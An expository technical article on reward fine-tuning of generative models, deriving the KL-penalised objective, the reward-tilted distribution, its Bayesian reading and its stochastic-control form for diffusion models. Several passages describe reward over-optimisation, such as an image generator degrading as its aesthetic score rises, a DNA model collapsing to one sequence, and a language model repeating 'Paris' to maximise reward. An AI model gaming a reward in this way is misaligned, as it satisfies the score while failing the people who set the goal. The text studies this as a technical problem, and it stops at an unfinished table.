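# The reward-tilted distribution as an alignment target for generative models

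## Generative models, reward models and the penalty for leaving the base model

Reward fine-tuning further trains a generative model so that its outputs earn higher ratings. The model may generate text, images or molecules. The rating may come from a second network that approximates human judgement, or from a program that checks the answer. AI companies use the technique to turn raw language models into assistants. Researchers in biology and chemistry use it to steer models of DNA, proteins and small molecules towards desired properties such as stability or binding strength.

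Generative models need alignment because pre-training teaches them to produce new examples like those in a large collection, and the collection includes a great deal that nobody would ask for. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large language model from Meta that had received only pre-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The output imitates web text fairly well, but it is a poor answer.

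The obvious remedy is to train for a high rating and nothing else. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, showed what that does to pictures. The systems are history by now, but the failure is easy to see in them. The image generator was Stable Diffusion v1.5, the prompts named common animals, and the rating came from the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that guesses how good people would think a picture looks. When the team trained on the aesthetic rating alone, the generator had stopped producing meaningful pictures by about the tenth round of training, at an average rating near 7. The rating kept rising anyway, to 8.80. A second run added a penalty for moving away from the original generator. It reached 8.62, slightly less than the first, and it still drew detailed, realistic animals. (The comparison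 is not perfectly clean, since the penalised run also learned a new distribution for the starting noise.)

Nobody can measure the true beauty of a picture, so the same team also ran a task with known answers, which was to design DNA sequences eight letters long that bind strongly to certain human proteins. They fitted the rating network to half of the laboratory measurements and kept the real values for checking. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model produced the same sequence every time, with a predicted binding of 1.0 and a true value of 0.76. With the penalty, the prediction fell only slightly, to 0.99, while the true value rose to 0.88.

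### Models as probability distributions

Defining "moving away" precisely requires treating a model as a probability distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio, so that sampling from the distribution gives new examples. Here x is a finished output, and p_base(x) is the probability that the pre-trained model, called the base model, produces it. (For images, p_base(x) is a probability density, which changes nothing below.) Most models also take a prompt, and each prompt has its own distribution, but the notation omits the prompt.

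A language model builds its distribution token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If the first token has probability 0.2 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.1. The model generates text by drawing one token at a time from these conditional probabilities. Anyone who can run the model can also multiply them to compute the exact probability of any given text.

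Diffusion and flow models, which dominate image generation, work differently. They start from pure random noise and move it, in many small steps, to a finished sample. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe the whole family as transport: the model carries probability from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the distribution of the data. Let time run from t = 0 (noise) to t = 1 (finished sample); many papers run it the other way. The simplest transport follows an ordinary differential equation, or ODE,

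dX_t / dt = v_t(X_t),

where v_t(x) is a velocity, the direction and speed with which a sample at point x should move at time t. A network learns this velocity in training. All the chance lies in the starting noise, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

The alternative is a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, which injects fresh noise at every step. Left alone, the extra noise would smear the distribution out. A correction to the velocity prevents this:

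dX_t = [ v_t(X_t) + ½ σ(t)² ∇ log q_t(X_t) ] dt + σ(t) dW_t.

Here σ(t) sets how much noise enters at time t, dW_t is the noise, and q_t is the distribution of the half-finished samples at that time. The term ∇ log q_t points in the direction in which their density rises fastest. It is called the "score", though it is unrelated to a reward.

With the correction, the noise level does not affect the distribution. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) includes a short proof. Noise changes the density at the rate ½σ²Δq_t, where Δ = ∇·∇ is the Laplacian. The correction changes it at the rate −∇·(½σ² q_t ∇ log q_t). Since q_t ∇ log q_t = ∇q_t, the second rate equals −½σ²Δq_t, and the two cancel for any σ(t) ≥ 0, leaving the equation for the ODE. A single trained model therefore yields one deterministic sampler and a family of noisy ones, all with the same distribution at every moment,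 including when the samples are finished.

That equality assumes that the network has learned the velocity and the density gradient exactly and that the computer solves the equation exactly. In practice, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) notes, both steps introduce errors. The equality also covers only the distribution at each single time. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out that the ODE and the SDE have different distributions over paths, where a path is the whole sequence of states from noise to finished sample. In the SDE, two samples can start from the same noise and end as different pictures. This difference matters little for the base model, but it becomes important when someone trains the model on a reward, because much of that training works on paths.

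### Where the reward comes from

A reward r(x) is a number that rates output x. Two sources are common.

A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to give outputs a numerical score. For language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. The network is typically itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score. The aesthetics predictor is also a reward model. A reward model's scores are estimates, and they are most reliable for inputs similar to its training data.

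A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and writes out its working and a final answer. A program extracts the answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs its code against known cases such as fib(10) = 55. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Most set-ups with verifiable rewards use no learned reward model. The check establishes a fact about the output rather than estimating a preference, but it covers only what someone chose to test.

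In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is itself a policy, and its action is the whole answer to a prompt (or, in a finer description, the next token). For diffusion models, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, treat every denoising step as a decision. The network computes the mean of a normal distribution, the next state is drawn from that distribution, and the reward is given only at the end of the chain. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms then apply to diffusion models with little change.

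### Measuring the departure from the base model

The usual measure of how far a fine-tuned model p has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / p_base(x) ].

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier an output is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model, where the outputs are drawn from the fine-tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

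Suppose a base model can give only two outputs, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning moves it to an even split. Then

KL(p ‖ p_base) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511,

with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(p_base ‖ p) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

KL is thus not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". Reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p_base), averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs, and forward KL is KL(p_base ‖ p). Some papers swap these names, so the formula is more reliable than the name.

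The difference matters most when one model gives zero probability to an output that the other produces. If the fine-tuned model always answers B, the reverse KL is log(1/0.1) = 2.30, but the forward KL is infinite because the fine-tuned model never produces an output that the base model produces nine times in ten. If the fine-tuned model instead starts to produce some output C to which the base model gave probability zero, the reverse KL is infinite. Pre-training commonly minimises the forward KL, with the data distribution in place of p_base, and Lai and colleagues explain that this forces the model to put some probability everywhere the data lie. Reward fine-tuning ordinarily uses the reverse KL, which puts an infinite penalty on producing outputs that the base model never produces, but only a finite penalty on dropping outputs that it often produces.

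### The objective

Putting reward and penalty together gives the standard objective of reward fine-tuning. Choose the distribution p that makes the following as large as possible:

J(p) = E_{x∼p}[ r(x) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base).

This is the expected reward of the fine-tuned model's outputs, minus β times the model's divergence from the base model. The coefficient β > 0 sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given increase in divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. Both works by Uehara and colleagues write α instead of β, and some other papers use the inverse, λ = 1/β.

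The two-output model shows how the balance works. Let A earn reward 0 and B reward 1.

| Fine-tuned model | Expected reward | KL(p ‖ p_base) | J with β = 1 | J with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 10% of the time (base model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| B 90% | 0.90 | 1.76 | −0.86 | 0.46 |
| B always | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.42 |

With β = 1, each of the larger moves away from the base model adds more penalty than reward, so the base model scores highest of the four. With β = 0.25, a large move adds more reward than penalty, but giving B 90% of the time scores higher than always giving it, because raising the probability of B from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.10 to the reward and 0.14 to the penalty.

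Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use the KL penalty as of 2026, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes KL-regularised reward maximisation as the most common formulation for image and other continuous models. The penalty is easier to compute for language models, where it is enough to generate texts and add up, token by token, the differences between the tuned and base models' log-probabilities. There is no practical way to compute the probability of a finished image under a flow model, so methods for these models tend to penalise the divergence between whole generation paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between finished samples and can be larger.

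The objective has exactly one optimum, the tilted distribution p*, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the total is one. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. According to *WTF?!* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning flow models, existing methods for diffusion and flow models are built around this distribution and aim to sample from it approximately.

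Sharing an objective does not guarantee that a method reaches the optimum, p*, so whether each method does, and where it ends up if it doesn't, are open questions. In a third experiment, Uehara and colleagues tuned a model of fluorescent proteins in two ways, with the same base model, reward and β. Their own method ended with a reward of 0.98 at a divergence of 32. Proximal Policy Optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, ended with a reward of 0.96 at a divergence of 95. The second result is worse on both terms, so it cannot be the optimum, but the comparison does not show whether the first one is.

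The other question is whether people should want the tilted distribution, even if every method could reach it exactly. It is the best distribution only given the base model's tendencies, the reward with any mistakes it contains, and someone's choice of β.

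## How the tilted distribution is derived and what it does to probabilities

The derivation needs only a little algebra. KL is an average over the fine-tuned model's outputs, and so is the expected reward, so both terms of the objective fit under one sum:

J(p) = Σ p(x) [ r(x) − β log( p(x) / p_base(x) ) ].

Since r(x) = β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / ( p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ].

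The denominator is the base probability reweighted by exponentiated reward. Over all outputs it adds up to the normalising constant

Z = Σ p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β),

and dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Writing the denominator as Z · p*(x) and taking log Z out of the sum leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p = p* and negative otherwise. The tilted distribution p* is therefore the only maximizer, with a score of β log Z. *DreOPD* (2026), which proposes a training method for flow models, uses the same derivation with integrals in place of sums.

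The penalty in the objective, KL(p ‖ p_base), measures how far p has moved from the base model, whereas the divergence in the last line, KL(p ‖ p*), measures how far p still is from the target.

The last line also gives the score of every other distribution. As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out, a candidate falls short of the optimal score by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. In the earlier two-output model, A has base probability 0.9 and reward 0, and B has base probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 0.25, Z = 0.9 + 0.1·e⁴ = 6.36, so the tilted distribution gives B 86% of the time and scores 0.462. A model that always gives B has divergence log(1/0.858) = 0.153 from the tilted distribution, so it scores 0.462 − 0.25 · 0.153 = 0.424, which agrees with a direct calculation. With β = 1, the tilted distribution gives B 23% of the time and scores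 0.159, compared with 0.10 for the base model, the best of the four candidates tried earlier.

A real network may be unable to represent p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, in that case, maximising J over the distributions the network can represent picks the one with the smallest KL(p ‖ p*).

The derivation requires only that Z be finite, a condition *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states explicitly. Any reward with an upper limit meets this condition, but a reward without one may not. For example, if the base model is a standard Gaussian and the reward is x², Z is finite only for β > 2. At smaller β, the reward grows faster than the penalty, so J has no maximum and the tilted distribution does not exist.

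### The odds formula

Z is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can carry out for a language model or an image generator. Dividing one tilted probability by another removes it:

p*(x) / p*(y) = [ p_base(x) / p_base(y) ] · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β ).

Tilting multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first output's reward minus the second's. Suppose a base model has three outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first has reward 0 and the other two have reward 1.

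| β | Output 1 (reward 0) | Output 2 (reward 1) | Output 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward | KL(p* ‖ p_base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

At β = 1, for instance, the three weights are 0.7, 0.2e = 0.544 and 0.1e = 0.272, which sum to Z = 1.516. The last column is the divergence of the tilt from the base. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the tilt's expected reward divided by β, minus log Z.

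Outputs 2 and 3 have equal rewards, so output 2 stays exactly twice as likely as output 3 in every row, and would for any choice of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) bases its account of lost diversity on this fact and on the exponential effect that a difference in reward has on the odds. At β = 0.001, one of the paper's examples of weak regularisation, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

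By the same formula, x is as likely as y under the tilted distribution when its reward is higher by β · log( p_base(y) / p_base(x) ). If x is a thousand times rarer than y under the base model, it needs about 6.9β more reward.

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes only Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Raising the rewards of all answers to one question by the same amount, and lowering those of all answers to another, leaves the optimum the same. Doubling both the reward and β also changes nothing, so a value of β is meaningful only when the scale of the reward is also given.

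Even with the scale settled, β is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the base model. With pass-or-fail rewards of 1 and 0, let A be the fraction of base outputs that pass. The tilted model then passes with probability

A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

Dymetman calculates the β that gives a pass rate of 90%. It is 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A base model that already passes 90% of the time needs no tilting, which corresponds to an infinite β. A single β also affects prompts differently. A β of 0.23 raises the pass rate to 99% on a prompt where the base model passes 50% of the time, but only to 7.5% on one where it passes 0.1% of the time. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a pass rate and working back to β.

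### Very large and very small β

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every output, so the tilted distribution approaches the base model. As β approaches 0, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, their probabilities keep the same ratios as in the base model. In the table, the probabilities in this limit are 0, ⅔ and ⅓, and those at β = 0.1 are already very close.

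For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman calls this limit the "filtered model", because it results from sampling from the base model and discarding the failures. Of all the distributions that always pass, it has the smallest KL from the base model, so even a tiny penalty makes it better than the others. If β is exactly zero, which removes the penalty, they all score 1, including a model that always gives output 2, one that always gives output 3, and any mixture of the two.

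A learned reward model usually gives every output a slightly different score, so the limiting distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output.

At every β above zero, the tilted distribution p* gives failures some probability, while the filtered model gives them none. KL(p* ‖ filtered) is therefore infinite at every such β, even though KL(filtered ‖ p*) shrinks to zero as β does and is 0.0001 in the example at β = 0.1. The filtered model can't serve as the target of the usual reverse KL, because every ordinary language model also gives failures some probability and its divergence would be infinite.

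### Outputs outside the base model's range

If p_base(x) = 0, then p*(x) = 0 for any reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make the same point about modes in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*: tilting a frozen model can preserve or reweight its existing modes but cannot create new ones.

Standard language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so outputs are rarely strictly impossible. But the range of the reward limits how much tilting can favor one output over another. With rewards between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply the odds of two outputs by at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If a correct proof has odds of one in a trillion against some worthless answer, tilting improves them to at most about one in 45 million, so the proof would still almost never be sampled.

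Unbounded rewards behave differently. Let the base model be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward be x itself. Multiplying the density e^(−x²/2) by e^(x/β) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 1/β. (*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives the general rule for all exponential families.) At β = 0.1, the tilted mean is ten standard deviations from the base mean, so the base model would almost never produce a typical sample from the tilted distribution, even though the two distributions have the same support.

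### The best reward for a given divergence

If some distribution q had a higher expected reward than p* with no more divergence from the base model, J(q) would be larger than J(p*), which is impossible because p* maximizes J. Each tilted distribution therefore has the highest expected reward possible without exceeding its own divergence from the base model, and as β varies, these distributions trace out the reward–KL frontier.

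In the example, the tilt at β = 1 is 0.46, 0.36, 0.18, with expected reward 0.54 and a KL of 0.12 from the base model. Giving all the added probability to output 2 instead produces 0.46, 0.44, 0.10, which has the same expected reward but a higher KL of 0.15. The difference of 0.03 equals the second distribution's KL from the tilt, as the identity for J implies at β = 1.

Each unit of divergence adds less reward as β falls. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds 0.22 to the reward and 0.33 to the divergence, while going from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 adds 0.24 to the reward and 0.75 to the divergence. Dymetman proves that the slope of the frontier at any point is β, so a small increase in KL divergence raises the reward by about β times that amount. For pass-or-fail rewards, the frontier ends at the filtered model, whose divergence from the base model is −log A (here 1.20), and moving further from the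 base model doesn't increase the reward.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) instead fix a limit on KL divergence from the reference model and maximize expected reward within it. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with β chosen so that its divergence equals the limit. They also show that if a model stays within the limit and comes within ε of the best possible reward, its KL from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. For a model within 0.01 of the best reward, this bound is 0.1 at β = 0.1 but 10 at β = 0.001. With a small β, two models can therefore have almost the same reward and divergence from the reference model and still produce very different outputs. This makes reward–KL plots, a common way to compare fine-tuning methods, a poor test of whether a method has reached p* when β is small.

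### Where the formula comes from

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the result to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). They studied projection, which means finding, among all distributions that satisfy a constraint, the one with the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution. If the constraint fixes the average of r, the answer is the given distribution tilted by r, and the required average determines β. Fixing the average reward and minimizing KL therefore gives the same frontier as before.

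Control theorists derived the same formula in a different way. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), who studied problems that penalize a controller for pushing a random system away from its natural behaviour. With the right penalty, exponentiating the value function turns a hard nonlinear equation into a linear one. Kappen, Gómez and Opper made the link to probability explicit in the title of their 2012 paper, *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, and a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine called the approach "control as inference".

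Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty to sequence models in 2017, in a method they described as "conservative fine-tuning", and applied it to dialogue in 2019 under the name KL-control. Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of that work. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) still described the motivation for the penalty as "not widely understood" and proposed one.

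### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalises. The tilted distribution has the same form, with p_base as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. To make the match literal, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no event O, roughly "this output is good", and set its probability given x to exp(r(x)). That requires r ≤ 0, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition if its maximum is subtracted, which leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

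Suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. A base model chooses between two replies with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier gives them a 0.2 and a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive. At β = 1, tilting multiplies each reply's probability by its chance of being inoffensive, which gives 0.12 and 0.36. Their sum, Z = 0.48, is the chance that a random reply from the base model is inoffensive. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution, 0.25 and 0.75, which is also the base model's distribution given that the reply is inoffensive. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the same equivalence but conditions on positive feedback from a user or a program.

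A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihoods, as if two independent judges had both approved the reply, and the probabilities become 0.07 and 0.93. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the penalty as a setting for the size of the update.

On this reading, reward fine-tuning is variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a Bayesian posterior. Korbak and colleagues conclude that people should separate the question of which distribution they want from the question of how to sample from it, whether by training or by filtering at generation time. A project can fail at either, and a better algorithm won't fix a badly chosen target.

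They also make the stronger claim that the penalty is a principled part of the problem rather than a patch. Without it, even a perfect reward leads to a model that produces only the top-scoring text. Korbak's forum post on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example from earlier work in which researchers rewarded a language model for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model came to repeat the word as often as it could. The filtered model would have written the base model's ordinary sentences about Paris, in their usual proportions.

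Several commenters were not persuaded. One argued that the best action is usually not random, that people who want variety should put it into the reward, and that staying close to web text "feels like more of a hack". This commenter thought the penalty was useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up. Another replied that human feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimise fully, in which case staying close to existing data is an important safeguard. Korbak thought much of the disagreement depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

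The algebra proves that the penalised optimum equals a posterior, but not that its prior and likelihood are good ones. The likelihood is genuine when r is the log-probability of a real event, as with the offensiveness classifier. The scale of a typical reward model is partly a matter of convention, so exp(r/β) is a likelihood mostly because we choose to treat it as one. The base model is a defensible prior for what people write, but less so for what an assistant ought to say.

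An older objection concerns the parent theory, "RL as inference". In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue that the popular version of this theory leaves out exploration, since an agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will learn later. The formula for p* still holds when the base model and reward function are fixed, because there is nothing left to learn. The objection applies again when a company collects new ratings on the outputs of the model it is training.

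Korbak and colleagues also admitted that their account did not explain a pattern Bai and colleagues had found in 2022: during training, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model. The frontier partly explains this pattern. In the Gaussian example, the gain in reward is 1/β and the divergence is 1/(2β²), so the gain equals √(2·KL). For small tilts, the gain for any reward is approximately √(2·KL) times the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. Trained models could follow such a square-root law without lying on the frontier, so the pattern is weak evidence that training reaches p*.

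### Almost any distribution is a tilt

Take any distribution q that gives zero probability wherever the base model does, and define a reward from it:

r_q(x) = β log [ q(x) / p_base(x) ].

Then exp(r_q/β) = q/p_base, with a reward of −∞ wherever q is zero. Multiplying by p_base gives q, whose probabilities already add up to one, so Z = 1 and p* = q. The argument uses no other property of q, so it applies equally to a carefully aligned assistant and to the collapsed DNA model that produced one sequence every time.

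Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p_base(x) ) + β log Z, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward. The unknown Z cancels in that difference, so they could fit a language model directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the same inversion to models that have already been fine-tuned, since any fine-tuned model is optimal for the reward implied by the ratio of its probabilities to those of its base model.

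Calling a model a tilted version of its base therefore conveys very little. The claim is testable only if r and β are fixed in advance. The log-odds between any two outputs must then shift from their value under the base model by exactly the reward difference divided by β, which anyone who can compute the probabilities can check.

A reward also need not contain any information about quality. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use the base model's own log-probability as the reward. The tilted distribution is then the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and normalised, so outputs that were already likely become more so. They show that the effect on a true measure of quality depends on how quality varies with the model's confidence, and their experiments on reasoning tasks support this. In the three-output example,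 the model is most confident in the one output that deserves no reward. At β = 1, the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the combined probability of the two outputs that deserve a reward falls from 30% to 9%.

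## Reward fine-tuning as a stochastic control problem

The formula for the tilted distribution uses each finished output's probability under the base model, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model because many different chains of small random steps can end at the same image. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues write the density of a finished sample as an integral over every possible sequence of intermediate states. With only two steps, from noise z through a half-finished y to a sample x, it would be

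p_base(x) = ∫∫ p(z) p(y | z) p(x | y) dz dy.

In practice, a sampler takes dozens of steps and each state is an array of thousands of numbers, so the integral is intractable. But each step is a simple Gaussian, whose mean comes from the network and whose variance comes from the noise schedule.

Fine-tuning therefore has to find the change to each step that makes the finished samples follow p*. Control theorists study problems of this kind, in which someone steers a randomly moving system towards a goal with the smallest total penalty. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, describes the aim as generating the tilted distribution in one pass, whereas rejection sampling would draw many base samples for each one it kept.

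### Setting up the problem

Start with the base model's noisy sampler,

dX_t = b(X_t, t) dt + σ(t) dW_t,

where the drift b is the learned velocity plus the correction that compensates for the added noise. Fine-tuning changes the drift. Write the change as σ(t)u, where the control u(x, t) depends on the current state and time:

dX_t = [ b(X_t, t) + σ(t) u(X_t, t) ] dt + σ(t) dW_t.

In practice, the control u that fine-tuning effectively adds can be computed by subtracting the base drift from the fine-tuned drift and dividing by σ(t), so u need not be a separate network.

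The reward arrives only at the end, when the sample is finished, but control costs something at every moment. The problem is to choose u to maximise

E[ r(X₁) − β ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ].

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) writes the same objective as a cost to minimise, with the signs reversed and β absorbed into the reward.

Because the cost is quadratic, a constant control has a lower cost than a stronger, shorter one that moves the sample equally far on average. Suppose that b = 0 and σ = 1. A control of 2 throughout moves the sample by 2 on average, at a cost of ½ · 4 = 2. A control of 4 for half the time moves it by the same average amount, at a cost of ½ · 16 · ½ = 4.

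### Girsanov's theorem

The quadratic cost looks like an arbitrary engineering choice, but it is exactly a KL divergence. Take two processes that start at the same point and have the same noise level but different drifts. Girsanov's theorem gives the ratio of the probabilities they assign to any path. It follows that the KL divergence between their path distributions is half the squared difference in drift, measured in units of the noise, added up over time and averaged over the paths of the first process. In symbols, with P_u for the controlled paths and P_base for the base paths,

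KL( P_u(· | X₀) ‖ P_base(· | X₀) ) = E_u[ ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ].

A single small step shows where this comes from. Over a time Δt, both processes make a Gaussian move with variance σ²Δt, and their means differ by σuΔt. The KL between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is

σ²‖u‖²Δt² / (2σ²Δt) = ½‖u‖²Δt.

The KL of a whole path is the expected sum of the KLs of its steps. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) use this rule in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* to connect their step-by-step penalty to the usual path penalty. Adding up the KLs of the steps and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the integral.

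The theorem requires the two processes to have the same noise level. The noise level can be determined from a path's roughness, so any mismatch makes the divergence infinite. The control also can't be too large, and Tang notes that a finite average of exp(½∫‖u‖² dt) is sufficient. If fine-tuning also changes the distribution of the starting noise, the path divergence gains a second term, the KL between the new and old starting distributions.

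### The value function

The value function V(x, t) is the best result that any control can still achieve from state x at time t, counting the expected final reward minus β times the remaining control cost. (Papers that minimise costs give it the opposite sign.)

Finding V looks like a hard optimisation problem, but the algebra behind the tilted distribution already solves it. Fix a state x at time t and consider all the paths that could follow. By Girsanov's theorem, what remains of the objective is an expected reward minus β times a KL divergence from the base model's paths. This is the standard fine-tuning objective with paths in place of outputs. The best distribution over paths therefore multiplies each path's base probability by exp(r(X₁)/β) and normalises, and the best score is β times the logarithm of the normalising constant:

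V(x, t) = β log E_base[ exp(r(X₁)/β) | X_t = x ].

The expectation uses only the base process, so in principle one could estimate V without optimisation, by completing the same partially generated sample many times with the base model and averaging the exponentiated rewards.

This average differs from the expected reward. Suppose that a half-finished picture has a 10% chance of ending with reward 1 and otherwise gets reward 0, as in the earlier two-output model. The expected reward is 0.1, but at β = 0.25 the value V is 0.46, which matches the optimal score in that example. V is higher because a control can make the good outcome more likely, and the gain in reward exceeds the penalty for departing from the base model. As β grows, V falls towards the expected reward. As β approaches zero, V rises towards 1, the best reward that the base model could still reach.

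Mirafzali and Marinescu identify this result with a variational formula that Boué and Dupuis proved in 1998. The 1998 theorems do not cover rewards with no lower bound, such as the logarithm of a probability, although the formula can still hold for them.

### The optimal control

During a short time dt, a control u raises the value by σu · ∇V dt on average and costs ½β‖u‖² dt. The difference is largest at

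u*(x, t) = (σ(t)/β) ∇V(x, t).

The optimal control pushes in the direction where the value rises fastest. It pushes harder when β is small and when there is more noise, since extra noise reduces the penalty for a given change of drift.

Substituting u* into the balance of gains and costs gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard equation for a value function in continuous time:

∂V/∂t + b · ∇V + ½σ²ΔV + (σ²/2β)‖∇V‖² = 0, with V(x, 1) = r(x).

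The squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear. Writing V = β log h produces another squared gradient, from the ΔV term, and the two cancel exactly. The result is a linear equation for h,

∂h/∂t + b · ∇h + ½σ²Δh = 0, with h(x, 1) = exp(r(x)/β),

whose solution is the base model's average of exp(r/β). The cancellation is the linearising trick of Kappen and Todorov, and it depends on the penalty matching the noise.

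The simplest example is a sample that starts at 0 and moves by noise alone, with b = 0 and σ = 1, so its final position follows a standard Gaussian. Let the reward be the final position. Then V(x, t) = x + (1 − t)/(2β), its gradient is 1 everywhere, and the optimal control is the constant 1/β. Under this control, the final position follows a Gaussian with mean 1/β, which is the tilted distribution found earlier for this reward. The control cost equals the KL divergence between the final distributions with and without control, 1/(2β²).

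The path divergence can exceed the divergence between finished samples, but the two are equal for the optimal controlled process from a fixed start. The optimal reweighting factor then depends only on where a path ends, so the process keeps the base model's proportions among paths that end at the same place and adds no divergence beyond that between finished samples.

A pass-or-fail reward gives a more interesting control. In this example, the base process is the same, β = 0.5, and the reward is 1 for samples that finish above 0 and 0 for all others.

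| Current position | Control at t = 0.5 | Control at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
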